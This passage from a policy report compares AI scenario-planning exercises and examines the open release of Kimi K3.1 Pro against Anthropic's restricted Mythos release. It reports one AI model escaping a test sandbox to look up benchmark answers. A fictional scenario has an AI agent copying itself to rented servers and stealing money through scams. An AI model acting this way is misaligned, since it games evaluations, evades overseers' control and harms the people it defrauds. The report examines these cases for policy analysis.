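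None of the events with reported effects on both axes clearly pushes towards Inclusive Governance. Protests come closest, but the shares of respondents expecting them to cause diffusion and concentration differ by only three percentage points, and most expected little effect on who builds AI. A planner who wants to include that world will need to combine events, such as an accident that frightens governments into adopting common rules after cheap training methods have already spread.

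One plausible explanation for the nationalisation rating is that a government that takes over a lab is likely to restrict what the lab shares and favour it over competitors, and rivals may then respond in kind. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that if the United States treats frontier AI purely as an asset to deny to China, both governments will feel more pressure to pull their labs closer to the state.

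The rating for an open-source release is harder to interpret. Publishing a model widens access to it but gives nobody the computing power to train the next one. Respondents may have thought that other developers would learn enough from published models to catch up. They may also have been thinking about access, although the question was about capability. If so, some of the 54 percent who expected diffusion may also have been forecasting wide use.

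### Why a treaty might concentrate capability

Brandt and Segal were surprised that 43 percent of respondents expected a binding treaty to concentrate frontier capability. Larger shares expected concentration from an accident, a nationalised lab or a US–China conflict, but the treaty result matters more to a planner because a treaty is the most obvious way to reach either coherent world. If the 43 percent are right, negotiating common rules would also tend to reduce the number of builders, making Regulated Bipolarity easier to reach than Inclusive Governance.

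They suggest that respondents were reasoning from nuclear weapons and imagined a Cold War arms control agreement that limits how many actors can have the technology. The order of the questions gives this some support. CFR mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, only in a later section of the questionnaire, so respondents who had nuclear treaties in mind when they rated the events had probably thought of them unprompted. The comparison was also circulating in the industry. The Cairo Review reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, cited the agency as a model for coordinating AI, potentially including China.

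The nuclear comparison supports more than one answer, however, because nuclear treaties did different things. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five nuclear-armed states and barred its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. An AI treaty on that pattern would concentrate capability almost by definition. SALT II, START and New START instead capped Washington's and Moscow's launchers and bombers at identical levels, according to CFR's *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* (2026) by Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on arms control with Russia and AI policy towards China. Those limits applied only to the two leading nuclear powers.

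If an AI treaty barred only the United States and China from training models beyond a certain level, the frontier would slow or stop, and other countries could catch up. The two leaders would have an obvious reason to prevent this by extending the limits to everyone, making their agreement more like the Non-Proliferation Treaty. So the 43 percent could be right about a treaty's eventual form, even if it first applied only to those two countries.

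A treaty could also concentrate capability without limiting the number of builders. If it required expensive tests and inspections, the richest developers could comply most easily. A ban on publishing the weights of the strongest models would remove one way for smaller developers to learn from them. But states could also include shared computing facilities or technical help in a treaty to persuade poorer countries to join.

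CFR asked respondents to rate the adoption of "a binding international AI treaty or governance framework" without specifying what it would require. One treaty that fits this description already existed. The Council of Europe (2026), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, calls its Framework Convention on AI the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. The convention aims to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and there is little reason to expect a treaty with that aim to affect how many actors can train a frontier model. Respondents who had it in mind could reasonably have answered that a treaty would have little effect on capability.

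The respondents might well have had the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in mind, since it was in the news while the survey was open. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, the Council of Europe announced, and Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June, the day before the survey closed. The convention also shows how far adoption can be from enforcement. It takes effect only about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The Dutch government's treaty database lists Canada, Israel and Japan as signatories that had not ratified it by June 2026. The EU took 20 months to ratify it after signing.

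That gap may help explain why more than a fifth of respondents, and perhaps nearly 30 percent, did not say that a binding treaty would make governance more coherent. Although CFR defines coherence as common rules with enforcement, a binding treaty can still leave out a major power or wait years for enough ratifications.

When asked who would probably have driven a binding framework if one emerged by 2035, the largest group of respondents chose a bilateral agreement between the United States and China. CFR's summary describes this as a dim prospect that would leave out most of the world. McGuire argues that an agreement governing AI development is "exceedingly unlikely" under present conditions. He estimates that American labs lead by six months to a year and says China still believes it can overtake them. He finds no case in which rivals of unequal strength agreed to regulate a strategically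 critical technology in a way that removed the leader's advantage, or that constrained the weaker side before it had concluded that the race was lost.

McGuire's favourite example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, because Mikhail Gorbachev had decided that his country could no longer afford the arms race. McGuire concludes that Washington should first convince China that it cannot catch up. On CFR's grid, this means going deeper into Contested Hegemony in the hope of reaching Regulated Bipolarity. This route is risky because the same pressure could convince China to spend more. It also does not lead to Inclusive Governance.

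### Whose expectations these are

The respondents know foreign policy better than they know AI. On a five-point scale, 73 percent rated their familiarity with international relations or global governance at 4 or 5, but only 39 percent did so for technical developments in AI. Of those who gave a profession, 17 percent worked mainly in AI or computer science research. The respondents' judgement probably deserves more weight on whether states will agree than on whether frontier models will become cheap to build.

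Of the 232 respondents who answered at least some of the optional questions about themselves, 84 percent were based in North America, 5 percent in Europe and 3 percent in East Asia and the Pacific. Sub-Saharan Africa, South and Southeast Asia, the Middle East and North Africa, and Latin America and the Caribbean each accounted for less than 1 percent. The Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036*, which surveyed 447 strategists and forecasters in late 2025, had a broader geographic reach, with respondents from 72 countries, although roughly half were US citizens.

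The missing regions could especially change the results on governance. According to Stanford FSI, debates about AI in many middle powers and emerging economies focus mostly on dependence on foreign suppliers, and people there often see cyberattacks, biological threats and rogue AI agents as remote. A North American expert may expect a serious accident to make countries agree on safety rules, while an official in a country that fears losing access to American models might expect Washington to use the accident as an excuse to cut it off. Because so few respondents came from those countries, the 70 percent figure mostly reflects how North Americans think the rest of the world would react.

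Age makes an even clearer difference, at least on capability. Of the 231 people who gave their age, 41 percent were 65 or older and only 1 percent were under 35. Concentration was expected by 61 percent of the 65 respondents aged 35 to 49, 53 percent of the 64 aged 50 to 64, and 32 percent of the 95 aged 65 or older. The 29-point gap between the youngest and oldest of these groups is too large to be plausibly due to chance, even with samples this small.

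The overall majority for diffusion therefore depends on the oldest respondents. In the two younger groups combined, about 74 of 129 people, or 57 percent, expected concentration. If the 80–20 split on governance was the same at every age, Contested Hegemony would be the largest world in the younger groups, with about 46 percent against 34 percent for Fragmented Multipolarity. Among those 65 or older, Fragmented Multipolarity would lead with 54 percent against 26 percent for Contested Hegemony.

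Brandt and Segal report the age gap without explaining it. Older experts have watched other technologies start out expensive and then spread, so they may see diffusion as normal. Younger experts may follow AI more closely and take the rising cost of training more seriously, or they may count actors differently. Comparing respondents who know AI well with those who don't would help to show which explanation is right. Without that comparison, planners have better reason to read the 46–54 split as a sign that these experts have no settled view on who will build frontier models than as a small lead for diffusion.

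## Four exercises that drew the axes differently: OECD, CFG, RAND and Gahntz

Four exercises from 2024 to 2026 divided up the future of AI along axes other than governance and the number of frontier developers. These axes differ in kind as well as in subject. Some are goals that governments would like to reach, some are outcomes that a policy might produce, and some are uncertainties that planners can do little about. A planner can tell them apart by asking what would change if the policy under test succeeded. Success would move the world along a goal axis by definition and along an outcome axis as a consequence, but it would leave an uncertainty mostly unchanged.

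### Goals as axes

The OECD's Global Strategy Group, a forum for officials from its member countries, met on 15 and 16 October 2024 to discuss how the world might govern AI, with a focus on emerging and developing economies. According to the OECD (2024), non-member countries and representatives of business and trade unions joined the first part. In the second part, the members discussed what the possible futures would mean for the OECD.

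The participants worked from four scenarios based on a two-by-two matrix. The axes were how much priority the global governance system gives to "safety and responsibility" and how much it gives to "inclusion and access" (OECD, 2024). In the ideal scenario, AI is trustworthy and benefits everyone. In the two "suboptimal" scenarios, the system pursues one aim at the expense of the other, and in the worst case it achieves neither.

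This ranking follows from the choice of axes. Nearly everyone wants AI to be safe and its benefits to be shared, so the corner with both is best and the corner with neither is worst, even before anyone writes the scenarios.

That suits a policy debate, because no delegation has to defend the worst corner and all of them can accept the best one as a shared aim. This leaves time to discuss the other two, where governments are likely to disagree. A country with several leading AI companies might accept narrower access in return for more safety, while a country that imports all its AI might see the same bargain as a way of shutting it out. The grid gives both a simple way to say which sacrifice they would refuse.

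The same feature makes the grid weak for stress-testing, which means checking how one policy would perform in each scenario. Suppose an official wants to test a licensing scheme for the strongest models. In the two scenarios where the world has put safety first, something like the scheme is probably already in place. In the other two, the world has neglected safety, so the scheme has presumably failed or never started. The official learns nothing about the scheme, because the success or failure of such policies is built into the axis. The grid also leaves out why the world put safety first. An accident, a treaty or a slowdown in AI progress could have caused it, and the scheme might do well after one and badly after another.

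The OECD's axes also assume that safety and access can vary separately. But at a meeting in November 2024, the organisation's own Expert Group on AI Futures discussed possible trade-offs between safety and openness and concluded that the risks and benefits depend on the context (OECD, 2025). If publishing the most capable models turned out to be dangerous, the ideal corner might be impossible to reach with those models, and the grid would not show this.

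Governance alignment could also become a goal axis, with the aligned end treated as good by definition, because many people regard international agreement as good in itself. A planner can prevent this by allowing for aligned scenarios in which the major powers agree on bad rules, such as a standard too weak to prevent accidents or one so expensive to meet that poorer countries could not develop AI at all.

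The expert group had supplied scenarios for the October meeting. In its first year it had identified and ranked more than 100 possible benefits, risks and policy priorities. Its members now asked instead for an exercise about how AI's capabilities might develop, and one of them argued that planners need to understand the technology first. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) took this approach. It has four classes of scenario, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and it judges all four plausible up to 2030. Within 16 months, the OECD had moved from axes that all its members could support to the question of how AI will progress, which they could not settle by agreement.

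### Speed of progress as an axis

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), uses the speed of AI progress and the concentration of AI development as its two axes. At the fast end of the first axis, AI automates AI research and capabilities grow rapidly towards fully autonomous, general-purpose agents. At the gradual end, progress levels off and developers turn to narrower systems. The second axis runs from a single dominant developer to many competing ones.

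CFG used these axes to help readers compare its finished scenarios, not to derive them. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) call the axes "not precisely defined" and each scenario's position approximate.

To write the stories, CFG's staff listed 25 factors that could change major policy decisions, then kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, which gave 512 combinations of answers. Like the UK government, they used morphological analysis to narrow these down, discarding irrelevant and implausible combinations and grouping the rest into about ten types. Twenty outside experts, none directly affiliated with the AI industry, commented on the drafts.

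Governance and access are both among the nine factors, and the Centre for Future Generations defines them more precisely than most exercises. For governance, it asks whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the development of AI models above some threshold. For access, it asks whether anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations, the basic calculations whose total number measures the size of a training run.

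An observer in 2030 could answer either question with a yes or a no, but the governance question is narrow. If every major power adopted and enforced the same safety tests but let companies develop whatever passed, CFG would classify this as no agreement. That world would be strongly aligned under the definition of governance alignment used here.

The five scenarios each have two endings:

- In **Plateau**, AI runs short of good training data and becomes useful without becoming general. One ending is calm, with cheap models running on phones and laptops. The other brings a wave of automated hacking.
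- In **Big AI**, a few American companies dominate, and the United States begins to restrict open models after a series of deepfake crises. The companies either power an economy of digital workers or become so indispensable that governments cannot challenge them.
- In **Arms Race**, the United States and China compete for a decisive advantage and neglect safety. This leads either to war, with an invasion of Taiwan, or to a long and tense balance.
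- In **Diplomacy**, an AI incident persuades governments to cooperate. A global licensing system follows, or else a pause that breaks down into mistrust.
- In **Takeoff**, AI automates its own development completely. The benefits are large, but people struggle to stay in control.

The axes of speed and concentration leave out whether governments agree, which is the main difference between CFG's Arms Race and Diplomacy scenarios. Both start from the assumption that the largest training run becomes 3.25 times bigger each year, and in both, AI speeds up AI research. A planner using only speed and concentration would have little reason to write two separate scenarios.

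Diplomacy also shows how governance and access can change together. In the story, an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers in late 2027 and steals about $140,000, mostly through scams, before its developer and the US military shut it down. Governments hold an emergency summit and start planning an international monitoring agency, but a year later the agency is still mostly under discussion. Then the most cautious American developer announces that it can no longer make its newest model safe to release. It asks the US and Chinese governments to ban models above a certain capability, including those used only inside companies.

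The two presidents distrust each other too much for that. In Özcan and colleagues' scenario, both countries keep developing stronger models internally but stop companies from releasing them, and they ban open models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. Each side can check the other's compliance because a public release is hard to hide. Rivals who cannot inspect each other's data centres may therefore find it easier to agree on limiting access than on limiting development. This is another reason, besides the one the Government Office for Science's experts gave, to expect common rules and closed models to occur together.

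The more violent ending of Plateau leads to a similar outcome through different events. A company publishes a powerful model with safeguards that are supposed to survive modification. A research group removes them in December 2027, and criminals use the altered versions to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments. The United States, the EU and China then pass matching laws against publishing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

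These stories are weaker evidence about openness than they appear, because the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) left out futures in which powerful open-weight models circulate without large-scale misuse. It considered those futures plausible but less relevant to policy. That is a reasonable choice for officials preparing for trouble, but it means the number of stories with powerful open models that end badly reflects which futures CFG chose to include.

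#### Does speed matter more than governance or access?

The argument for putting speed first is that it limits the other two factors. CFG rejected every combination with an AI arms race but no automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not treat AI as a top security priority without the rapid gains that automation brings. That exclusion alone removes 128 of the 512 combinations. When progress is slow, open models also catch up more easily and states have more time to negotiate. In Diplomacy, where progress is fast, the plans for a monitoring agency fall behind the technology within a year. The Government Office for Science also groups its 2026 scenarios by speed first.

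CFG's rejection of a slow arms race is open to doubt. States can race towards a capability they only expect to have. A government that believes its rival is close to automating AI research may spend tens of billions of dollars even if it is wrong. Fast AI progress probably makes a race more intense, but a race can start without it.

The main reply is that governments have more influence over governance and access than over speed. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND study by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), uses centralisation as an axis partly for this reason. It notes that American export controls on chips can affect how many large computing clusters exist. Governments can also ban or encourage the publication of models, and international agreements depend entirely on their decisions. But no government can decide whether larger training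 runs will keep producing better models. Officials who test their plans only against speed learn what they may have to cope with, but not much about which rules to propose.

This reply is right about policy, but it creates a problem for scenario planning, where the axes are supposed to be forces the planner does not control. The problem is more serious for American officials, who can partly choose whether American companies publish their models, than for officials in Portugal or Kenya, who have to take access as given. Governance alignment is a safer axis because even the United States cannot bring it about without China.

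Governments also have some control over speed. In Diplomacy, CFG assumes that a major incident in 2028 considerably slows the growth of training runs. A treaty limiting the size of training runs could do the same, in which case governance would determine speed.

The speed of AI progress probably has a larger effect on how much good or harm AI does by 2030, while governance and access are more useful for comparing rules. A planner can use all three. *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, used a grid with four axes: coordinated or fragmented governance, research led by markets or by governments, exponential or logarithmic progress, and AI that automates work or assists workers. A simpler method is to keep the governance and access matrix and test each policy twice in all four worlds, once with fast progress and once with slow.

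The slow version should start later than CFG's Plateau, in which progress has flattened by late 2026 and investors are losing interest. In reality, AI was still improving quickly in 2026, so any slowdown before 2030 would start from much more capable systems than those in Plateau.

#### A stress test with CFG's scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) later used its five scenarios to test policies for Europe in *AI Preparedness*. Evaluators rated more than 40 proposals on urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance in each scenario, and kept 20 that did well across all five. One was a unified European capital market. The evaluators considered it critical in Big AI and Arms Race, where access to money decides who can compete, and useful but less urgent in Plateau.

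Half of the 20 policies are not specific to AI. That is likely when looking for policies that work in every scenario, since more capital and expert staff help in almost any future. Rules on open models are less likely to meet that test, because a ban might prevent a disaster in one scenario and only protect a few large companies in another. CFG does recommend funding research into safeguards that are harder to remove, partly because they would reduce the pressure to restrict open models. Funding this research does not require predicting whether access will become more open or more closed.

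### Outcomes as axes

In the RAND study, Pavel and colleagues examine how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would change the balance of power between countries. They define AGI as AI able to perform any intellectual task that humans can, and assume that it is possible and would be transformative. Their first axis is whether one actor leads development or several race closely. The second is the geopolitical result, for which they chose four possibilities, making eight scenarios.

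| | AGI empowers the United States | AGI empowers US adversaries | AGI weakens both | AGI development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several developers** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One leading developer** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The researchers reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios and revised them after interviewing 26 experts on AI and geopolitics. They looked for the futures with the largest effects, including improbable ones, so the eight scenarios are not a sample of likely futures. Because the interviewees disliked the idea that the United States would simply win or lose, two of the four columns describe worlds in which AGI strengthens neither the United States nor its rivals.

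An outcome axis is a problem in a stress test because it fixes in advance the result the test is meant to find. In Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads, companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI. The United States and its allies then restrict access to chips and data, their rivals cannot make full use of their own breakthroughs, and the American lead grows. An official who wanted to know whether export controls work could not learn this from the scenario, because the controls had to work for it to end with the United States ahead. In Cold War 2, America's adversaries come out ahead, so any controls must have failed or mattered too little.

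The columns also group worlds that need different policies. Development might halt because every government judged the risk too great, or because a war made it impossible, as in Mushroom Cloud Computing. The effect on AGI is the same, but the first world may have close cooperation between states and the second has none.

Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the two axes are also "not fully independent". Governments' decisions affect how many developers there are, and cheaper training makes it harder for any one country to dominate. Some cells therefore need more explaining than others. It is easy to see how a single American developer could empower the United States, but if anyone can train AGI cheaply, the writers have to find some other source of American advantage.

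RAND's grid works better in the opposite direction, from the result back to its causes. The researchers drew on assumption-based planning, a RAND method in which planners list what must be true for a plan or scenario to hold, then watch for signs that it is failing. The coalition of democracies, for example, assumes that the United States keeps its lead in AI research and talent. An official who wants that future can monitor the lead and ask what would protect it. This is a sensible use of an outcome axis because the official has already chosen an outcome and is looking for ways to reach it.

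The outcomes also reflect an American point of view. Every column is about the United States and its adversaries, so an Indian or Brazilian planner would have to work out separately what each one meant at home. Pavel and colleagues considered a fifth result, in which both the United States and its adversaries gain relative to the rest of the world, but folded it into the first two columns because they judged that such gains usually favour one side. This leaves no separate column for an agreement that benefits both rivals, which is what supporters of common rules mainly hope for. In the coalition scenario, the United States and the European Union take a joint approach to AGI, but they use it to deny AGI to their adversaries. That world still counts as fragmented if the test is whether the major powers share rules.

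### Cheap AI without open weights

In *Who Wins AI?* (2026), Maximilian Gahntz asks who will capture the money that AI generates and what European governments can do to spread it more widely. Gahntz is a senior fellow at Mozilla but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. Its axes are how interchangeable AI models will become (what economists call commoditisation) and how much money it will take to build a competitive model.

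In **Generic AI**, models are interchangeable and cheap to build, like medicines after their patents expire. In **Brent Crude AI**, named after a type of crude oil, they are interchangeable, but only a few very rich companies can afford to produce them. In **Big AI**, models differ and each generation costs more than the last, so the largest technology companies keep control. In **Specialized Frontiers**, models are affordable to build, but the best ones for particular fields stay ahead because their makers own data nobody else has.

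Both of Gahntz's axes are uncertainties for a European official, who can do little about how much a frontier training run costs, and neither has an obviously good end. Gahntz concludes that Specialized Frontiers is Europe's strongest scenario because of Europe's industrial companies and their data, but that conclusion comes from working through the scenario, whereas the OECD's ideal corner was ideal from the start. The exercise also shows that companies supplying chips and computing power do well in all four scenarios, so each scenario carries some risk of excessive concentration. This result could not have been deduced from the axes alone.

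Gahntz places Specialized Frontiers at the end of the axis where models are not commoditised, yet says that general-purpose models become "largely interchangeable" in that scenario. The not-commoditised label seems to refer only to the specialised models, so a planner who used this axis would have to say which models it covers.

Brent Crude AI is the most useful of the four for the question of open and closed models. If several companies sell models that do the same job, customers can leave any company that charges too much, and competition should push prices down towards the cost of running the models. Millions of people and firms could then afford capable AI even if no company had published its weights.

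Events in 2026 suggest how this could happen. In *A Change in AI Strategy*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had cut the price of its Luna model by more than 80 percent to win customers. He also reported that AI prices overall had fallen by 41 percent while usage had risen by 50 percent, and concluded that models may have just become commodities. About a month of evidence is weak support for that conclusion, and a company that lowers its prices to gain market share can raise them later. Still, the cut shows that a developer can choose to make AI much cheaper without giving anyone a copy of the model.

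A lower price lets more people afford a model without changing what they are allowed to do with it. This is good for safety in one respect, because the developer can still watch for misuse and cut off the people responsible. The low price also helps innovation by letting more firms afford to build products, but independent researchers cannot take the model apart or adapt it freely.

Interchangeable models also offer limited protection against dependence. A European hospital can switch suppliers if one raises its price, but not if all of them are American and the US government blocks exports. Neither of Gahntz's axes covers relations between states, so a planner has to add this possibility.

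Commoditisation is therefore a poor substitute for access as an axis. It would not work well as a third axis either, because it is linked to access. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with suitable hardware can sell the use of it, and buyers have little reason to prefer one seller to another. Open weights tend to make models interchangeable, though closed models can be interchangeable too. Brent Crude AI belongs in the closed half of a governance and access matrix, however low its prices fall, and a planner can include it by writing low prices into one of the closed scenarios.

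The table compares the design of the four exercises.

| Exercise | Axes | Kind of axes | Horizon | Audience | Futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2024 | Safety and responsibility; inclusion and access | Two goals | No year in its outline | Government delegations, with business and trade unions | Four: one ideal, two suboptimal, one worst case |
| Centre for Future Generations, 2025 | Speed of progress; concentration of development | Two uncertainties, used as a map | 2029 to 2032, depending on the story | Policymakers, especially in Europe | Five, with two endings each: Plateau, Big AI, Arms Race, Diplomacy, Takeoff |
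| Pavel and colleagues, 2025 | Centralisation of development; geopolitical result | One uncertainty, one outcome | Long run, with no fixed year | US policymakers | Eight, from two levels of centralisation and four results |
| Gahntz, 2026 | Commoditisation; capital barriers to entry | Two uncertainties | No year in its summary | European policymakers | Four: Generic AI, Brent Crude AI, Specialized Frontiers, Big AI |

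## Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos: what open and closed release do to safety and innovation

Developers decide how much access to give for each model they release. In 2026 two companies made opposite choices about models that turned out to be about equally good at hacking. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone can download it. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, gave its Mythos models only to organisations it had approved.

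### How DeepSeek changed expectations

In January 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Few people in 2024 would have expected such a company to publish a model this strong. Investors had assumed that the best AI would need ever more expensive chips, and after the release Nvidia, which sells most of those chips, lost about 17 percent of its market value in a day.

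Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that R1 came out 130 days after the first closed model with the same score. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, had been closer to the frontier, at 71 days behind. R1 was surprising because a Chinese company had come so close at such a low cost, even though Washington had barred Chinese developers from buying the most advanced chips. According to Fortune (2026), the export controls made these developers look for ways to use their computing power more efficiently. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the shortage "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency". But in July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

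R1 changed people's expectations more than their behavior. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that nobody used it for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but their contrast with 2026 is fair. They judge that Kimi K3 (the predecessor of K3.1 Pro) and GLM 5.3 (from the Chinese developer Z.ai) can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

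Before R1, planners could assume that strong open models came from a few American companies, which might stop releasing them. After R1, the supply also depended on Chinese companies, which American law could slow but not stop.

### Moonshot's attempt to publish a safer model

Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer improves a model's skills after initial training on a large body of data. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2 percent.

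Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company posted them on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model during the 12 days before it published the weights.

Before the release, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and from the practice tasks used in post-training, but kept the model's general coding skills. Its stated aim was "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

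Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts with an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the published version solved 81 percent, and K3 solved 33.3 percent. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). One likely reason is that finding flaws in programs takes much the same skill as writing programs, and Moonshot was trying hard to improve the model's programming.

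Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7 percent on the same test. The uncut Kimi would have beaten that score but the published version did not, so the company met its aim in this narrow sense. The aim is weak, though, because it compares a model with its competitors and not with the harm it could do. Whenever a competitor releases a model that is better at hacking, Moonshot can publish a better one too. A developer with this policy won't be the first to release a dangerous ability, but it may well release one after a competitor does.

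### What publishing weights costs in safety

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor its use, repair its safeguards or withdraw it. The only protections left are those the developer trained into the model. AISI notes that people with the weights can often easily undo refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Removing dangerous material from the training data is probably harder to undo, since the model has less hidden capability to recover, although someone with the right data and enough computing power could teach the model what Moonshot left out.

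When AISI tested K3.1 Pro for *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model refused none of the hacking tasks, so the testers did not have to modify it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes open models in general as a few months behind the best closed ones in ability but far behind them in safety.

Developers cannot recall a model once they release its weights, which matters most when its faults are discovered late. In August 2026, Kimi K3 drew attention for escaping a closed test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot can train that behaviour out of later models, but it cannot fix the copies other people already have.

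### What publishing weights gives in return

Published weights let people outside the company examine a model directly, which AISI says some kinds of safety research require, including some of its own. But outsiders can examine only what the developer publishes. Moonshot did not release the uncut version of K3.1 Pro, so they can't check the 90.5 percent score. They also can't easily confirm what Moonshot removed from the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Outsiders can still test what the published model can do, which matters most to the people it might harm.

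Open models also push prices down. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives Moonshot's prices as $2 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $10 per million output tokens, half of what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same as Kimi, but only Moonshot has to compete with other companies selling its model. Fireworks, which hosts open models, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, which Cloutier and colleagues put at twice the volume of OpenAI's developer interface at the end of March.

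This competition could slow innovation. Cloutier and colleagues describe a fear that commoditisation would ruin the leading developers' profits, which help pay for the next frontier model. There was little sign of a slowdown by December 2026, when Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index that Raschka uses, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Other companies can also build on an open model. According to Fortune, the coding start-up Cursor used an earlier Kimi model to help build its programming agent, and Thinking Machines, an American developer, used one to generate early training data for its own model.

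Mozilla gives examples of models that large companies have little reason to supply. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. A Swiss public consortium published a national model with its data and code.

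Finally, users of an open model depend less on its developer and on the developer's government. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. No government can cut off people who have already downloaded Kimi, for the same reason that no one can recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous.

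Users of open models still depend on developers to release new ones. Raschka finds that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026, compared with 93 days for Kimi. A European company that moves from Claude to the strongest open model therefore replaces an American supplier with a Chinese one, though it can keep any model it has already downloaded.

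### Anthropic's restricted release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said that its hacking ability was too dangerous for a general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it offered the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI puts the programme's cost at more than $100 million. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

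In June, Anthropic released its next model as two products. The public could buy Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards pass some risky requests to a weaker model. Organisations that Anthropic had vetted could apply for Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. In November, Anthropic released a new pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Both products in each pair use the same underlying model, so one model has two positions on the access scale.

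#### Time, monitoring and withdrawal

Restricting Mythos gave defenders a head start, because a company that runs a widely used program could search it for flaws with a tool that most attackers did not have. Mythos's lead over other closed models was short. Axios reported that within about a month, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete the same 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts.

Sceptics of Anthropic's caution have pointed out that the launch of GPT-5.5 did not cause a catastrophe. This is only weak evidence that the restriction was unnecessary, because GPT-5.5 is also a closed model. OpenAI could monitor its users and refuse dangerous requests, and the launch did not test what would happen if the weights were public.

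Anthropic can also change its rules after a release. Martin reports that on 8 December 2026 the company said it would block all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption. This followed reports that America's National Security Agency had pressed AI companies to limit such research. Moonshot could impose the same rule on customers of its service, but not on anyone running a downloaded copy.

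#### Who decides, and who can check

Under a restricted release, a private company decides which organisations get protection first. Starting with the makers of widely used software is sensible, since one fix can protect millions of people. But a small hospital that runs its own old program probably won't be on the list, and the makers of popular software can't fix that program. After the US order in June, access to Mythos also depended on nationality, even though a foreign bank might have needed it as much as an American one.

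The arrangement also concentrates power. A company that has a much better hacking tool than anyone else, or a government that can direct that company, could use the tool for attack or espionage as well as defence, and the public has to trust that neither will.

Outsiders also find it hard to check the developer's claims. Some critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's abilities, and Epoch AI tried to settle the matter by collecting the available public evidence. It concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI later tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards switched off. Most university researchers don't have comparable access to Mythos, but any with enough computing power can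 test Kimi.

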